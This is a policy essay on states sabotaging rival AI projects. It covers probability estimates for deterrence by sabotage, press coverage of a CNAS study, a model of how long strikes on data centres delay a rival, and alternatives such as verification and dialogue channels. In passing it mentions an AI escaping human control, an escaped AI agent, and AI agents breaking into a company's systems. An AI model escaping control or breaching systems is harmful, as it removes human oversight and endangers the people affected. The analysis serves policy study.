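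This answer is good on preparation but weaker on launching an attack, which requires a decision by a political leader who may not share the analysts' fears. Preparation is itself risky, because the victim may find the hackers' access and mistake it for an attack.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Governments' published positions on self-defence give that claim little support. The victim would probably believe that it had been doing lawful research and that the saboteur had struck first, and that belief would influence its response more than the saboteur's legal theory would.

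### A one in four chance

Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, has estimated how likely MAIM is to work as its proposers expect. He assumes the United States leads and China is the saboteur, and breaks the argument into three steps.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to topple the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power | 70% |
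| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent. Each figure is a personal judgement. The result would be 15 per cent if all three were ten points lower and 39 per cent if all three were ten points higher.

His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and causes a serious delay, but the United States does not back down. A government planning sabotage should fear this outcome most, and on his figures it is about two-thirds as likely as success. It would not necessarily mean war, since the United States could move its training to better-protected sites and continue.

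The estimate covers every method from cyberattacks to high-altitude nuclear explosions, so it does not show how often cyberattacks alone would be enough. Delaney thinks China would be much less willing to use more severe methods. He writes that cyberattacks are "already normalized", while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour.

Delaney is right about cyberattacks in general, but the ones that governments have come to regard as normal are mostly spying and brief disruption. Hardly any recorded attack has delayed a major national project by six months. Stuxnet may have, since estimates of the delay it caused range from a few months to two years. A cyberattack that met Delaney's standard would therefore be unusual, and the victim might not treat it as normal.

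Delaney also sees an advantage in China starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which could show where its red lines were and leave time to negotiate. Even claiming to have planted a hidden flaw in an American model might lead the US military to stop trusting that model, whether or not the flaw existed. But the more openly China used sabotage to send a message, the less it could rely on secrecy to keep the American response mild.

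### The CNAS study and its headlines

In an August 2026 CNAS study, Jacob Stokes considers the reverse case, in which China is close to AGI and the United States wants to stop it. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. His nine recommendations for Washington include running an exercise to test when and how it might intervene, tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

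Some press coverage was much more dramatic. The headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) made bombing sound like Stokes's advice. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was more accurate, because Stokes did write that the government should consider strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive ones. But he wanted officials to study the option and work out what intelligence would justify it, which is not the same as recommending an attack. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

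Stokes is more hopeful about cyberattacks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his view that using them to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He is right to be tentative, because no state is known to have tried such an attack against an equally strong rival.

Reactions to the study were mainly about bombing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might use them in future. SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report, reports that Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland.

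Hu does not speak for the government, and commentators can make threats that leaders would hesitate to carry out. But China could retaliate in ways that Iraq and Syria could not when Israel bombed their reactors.

In the RAND exercise described by Predd and colleagues, every player represented Washington. The exercise Stokes proposes could fill that gap if a separate team played Beijing and was free to choose its response. A good design would also require American players to say how long they wanted to delay the rival's AI project before they chose a weapon.

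Stokes argues in the same study that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to find uses for it that were worth the cost. If Washington believed this, it would have less reason to attack before AGI existed and more time for slower measures afterwards.

### How much time would bombs buy?

A quantitative model published online in 2026 estimates how long strikes on computing power would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. It starts from forecasts of each country's chips and of software improvements that let developers do more with the same chips. It then removes part of a country's computing power and calculates the delay. The scenarios differ in how much the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, and whether the strikes happen once or continue.

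A single attack on data centres achieves little, even if it destroys 90 per cent of a country's computing power, because so many new chips arrive afterwards. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a country's computing power doubles every year, and that an attack destroys three-quarters of it while factories keep delivering new chips on schedule. The country would reach four times its pre-attack computing power in about two years and three months, instead of two years. Destroying 90 per cent would delay it by only about two more weeks. If the attacker destroyed three-quarters of the chips and also halved the supply of new ones, the delay would be about 13 months.

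In the full model, too, attacks on chip factories cause much longer delays than attacks on data centres, nearly ten times longer at their peak. But attacks on factories work best early, because by the time a country has models powerful enough to frighten its rivals, it has already installed most of the chips it needs. An attacker would therefore cause the most delay by striking before it had good evidence of a threat, when its own leaders and allies would be hardest to persuade.

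The longest delays come from hitting data centres and factories together, then destroying most new computing power as it comes online. Even so, no attack launched in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Across all the scenarios, the likely delay is roughly one to five years. An attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites, including some in Taiwan, and could not prevent a determined rival from eventually succeeding.

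The victim could also recover much of the lost time by reallocating its surviving computing power. If the government took control of 90 per cent of that power and gave it to the leading developer for research, this would almost cancel out the delay from a one-off attack on data centres and factories. After a lighter attack, that developer could end up with more computing power for research than before.

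These results depend on uncertain forecasts, especially of how much AI will speed up its own development, and on the assumption that the victim keeps paying for new data centres. Investors might refuse to fund them after an air strike, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. The model covers only attacks on computing power, not the effect of losing power stations or key staff.

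Comparing "a strike" with "a cyber campaign" can therefore mislead. Destroying one data centre would be a limited act, but it would probably delay the project only briefly. A physical attack big enough to delay it by a year could mean bombing dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, which would be closer to the air campaigns against Iran than to the raid on Osirak.

No comparable model exists for cyberattacks. A researcher can estimate how many chips a country has and when new ones will arrive, but the delay from a cyberattack depends on weaknesses that nobody has published, how long the victim takes to notice, and how old its last clean copy of the AI model is. The delay could range from the few minutes it takes to restart a training run to the months it might take to find out which results are wrong.

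A cyberattack on one AI developer, like a bombing, leaves the rest of the country's AI industry working. If an attacker delayed the leading American developer by a year and another company was three months behind, the United States might lose only three months. To gain the full year, the attacker would have to sabotage several companies with different networks and staff, and each operation would increase the risk of discovery. If a government had concentrated its project in one organisation, sabotage would be simpler to plan, but that organisation would probably also have the best security.

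### What AI changes for saboteurs

Defenders have usually been able to limit repeated cyberattacks. Once they discover an intrusion, they can fix the weakness that allowed it, disconnect important machines from the internet and check who has access to them, so the attacker needs a new way in for a second attack.

AI may make it much cheaper to find new ways into a rival's systems. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of human experts has been the main barrier to cyber operations having strategic effects, and that AI will relieve that shortage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that attackers would have an advantage if the best AI remains expensive to run, because a defender has to examine every part of its systems while an attacker can spend the same money on one part.

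AI agents can already break into a real company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026. But a leading developer would have security staff watching its systems, and could use similar models to find its own weaknesses first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more broadly that existing defences would limit even attacks directed by AGI, and that AGI would have no reliable way into machines with no outside connection. Stuxnet did reach such machines, but only by removable drive.

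A break-in is also only the first part of sabotage. To delay a project by months, an attacker would have to cause damage that the developer could not quickly find and undo. Easier break-ins would therefore not necessarily cause longer delays.

If break-ins become easy, more groups will be able to attempt them, including criminals and states with few skilled hackers. A saboteur could hide more easily among so many suspects, but the victim might blame the wrong government and retaliate against it.

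Better cyberattack tools would also make past cases less reliable for predicting escalation. If AI makes severe attacks easy, a government could carry out the first cyberattack that sets a rival's most valued project back by a year, and it would have no comparable case to help it predict the response.

### One strike or six cyberattacks

This example uses invented numbers to show how risk can add up over a long campaign. Suppose a physical attack would delay a rival's project by 12 months and carry a 20 per cent risk of war. If each cyberattack would delay the project by only two months, the attacker would need six to gain the same time.

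If each of the six cyberattacks carried a 2 per cent risk of war, the chance of avoiding war through all six would be 0.98^6, or 89 per cent. That leaves a total risk of 11 per cent, a little over half the risk of the physical attack. But the victim might become angrier and more certain of the culprit each time, so the risk might rise with each attack, for example from 2 per cent to 3, 5, 8, 12 and then 18 per cent.

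| Cyberattacks so far | Total delay | Total risk of war at a steady 2% each | Total risk of war if the risk rises each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4 months | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6 months | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 8 months | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 10 months | 10% | 27% |
| 6 | 12 months | 11% | 40% |

If the risk rises with each cyberattack, the full campaign would be twice as dangerous as the physical attack, even though no single cyberattack would be as dangerous. The first four cyberattacks together would still carry less risk than the physical attack and would gain eight months. In this example, cyber sabotage is safer for a government that needs no more than eight months, but more dangerous if it needs a full year.

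Failures would make the campaign less attractive. If only half of the cyberattacks worked and failed ones were as provocative as successful ones, the attacker would need about 12 attempts. Even if the risk stayed at 2 per cent per attempt, the total risk would be 22 per cent, slightly more than for the physical attack.

The victim's defences would also improve. Suppose each successful attack caused a quarter less delay than the one before. Six attacks would then gain about six and a half months, and no number of attacks could gain eight. A government that had planned on a year would still have to choose between giving up and bombing. If it used four cyberattacks at the rising risks and then bombed, its total risk of war would be 34 per cent, assuming the earlier sabotage did not make the bombing more provocative.

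The 20 per cent figure for the physical attack is no more certain. If gaining a year meant hitting dozens of sites in China or the United States, the risk of war could be far higher, and even the worst cyber campaign in the table might be safer. A single cyberattack might also delay a project by much more than two months if it corrupted a model and stayed hidden. The comparison depends most on how quickly the risk rises with each further cyberattack and how much delay each one causes, and researchers have measured neither for attacks on an AI project.

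### Ways to avoid the choice

A state that mainly fears falling behind could steal the rival's model instead of damaging it. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a form of MAIM because it narrows the gap between the two countries. States have long tolerated industrial spying, so theft is probably less likely than sabotage to start a war. But theft wouldn't help a government that fears an AI escaping human control, since a second country would then have the dangerous model too.

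Mazarr proposes replacing the threat of sabotage with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI and make its society harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side wins everything, so he thinks both sides could safely wait.

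He accepts that promises alone would not be enough between governments with so little trust in each other. They may be useful mainly because a government would face worse consequences for sabotage if it had promised not to do it. If Mazarr is wrong and a small lead can suddenly become decisive, governments would find it hardest to keep such a promise when it mattered most.

Resilience, which is central to Mazarr's proposal, does not depend on trust. Frelinger and Mueller also favour it, and want the United States to develop defences against any military use a rival makes of advanced AI. A country that could defend itself against a rival's AI would have less reason to attack the project that produced it. A country whose own developers could recover from sabotage in days would also be less tempted to retaliate hastily.

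Some forms of resilience, however, could increase a rival's fear. Mazarr suggests concealing and dispersing AI facilities, as well as adding backups and spare capacity. A rival that could no longer see where the work was happening might assume the worst. Backups and spare capacity protect a project without hiding it, so they are probably the safer choice for a government that also wants to reassure its rivals.

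Reassurance would be more convincing if each side could check what the other was doing. Delaney recommends research on verification even for people who oppose MAIM, because any agreement to slow down would need it. Inspectors might count chips, confirm their locations and check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Wildeford and Delaney warn that this could be very difficult, particularly if developers learn to spread training across many small sites. Verification would also have to protect commercial and military secrets, or governments would treat inspectors as spies.

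The United States and China are already taking a smaller step. After meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS. In September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

Such a channel would be most useful when the cause of a failure was unclear, such as when a training run was ruined during a crisis over Taiwan. American officials could ask Beijing about the intruder's tools before deciding how to respond. They might not believe a simple denial, since a guilty government would deny it too. But Beijing could offer technical records that helped American engineers trace an escaped AI agent or a criminal group. If Beijing used the channel to hide its own sabotage and Washington later found out, American officials would have little reason to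 believe Beijing, or to help, when a Chinese training run failed.
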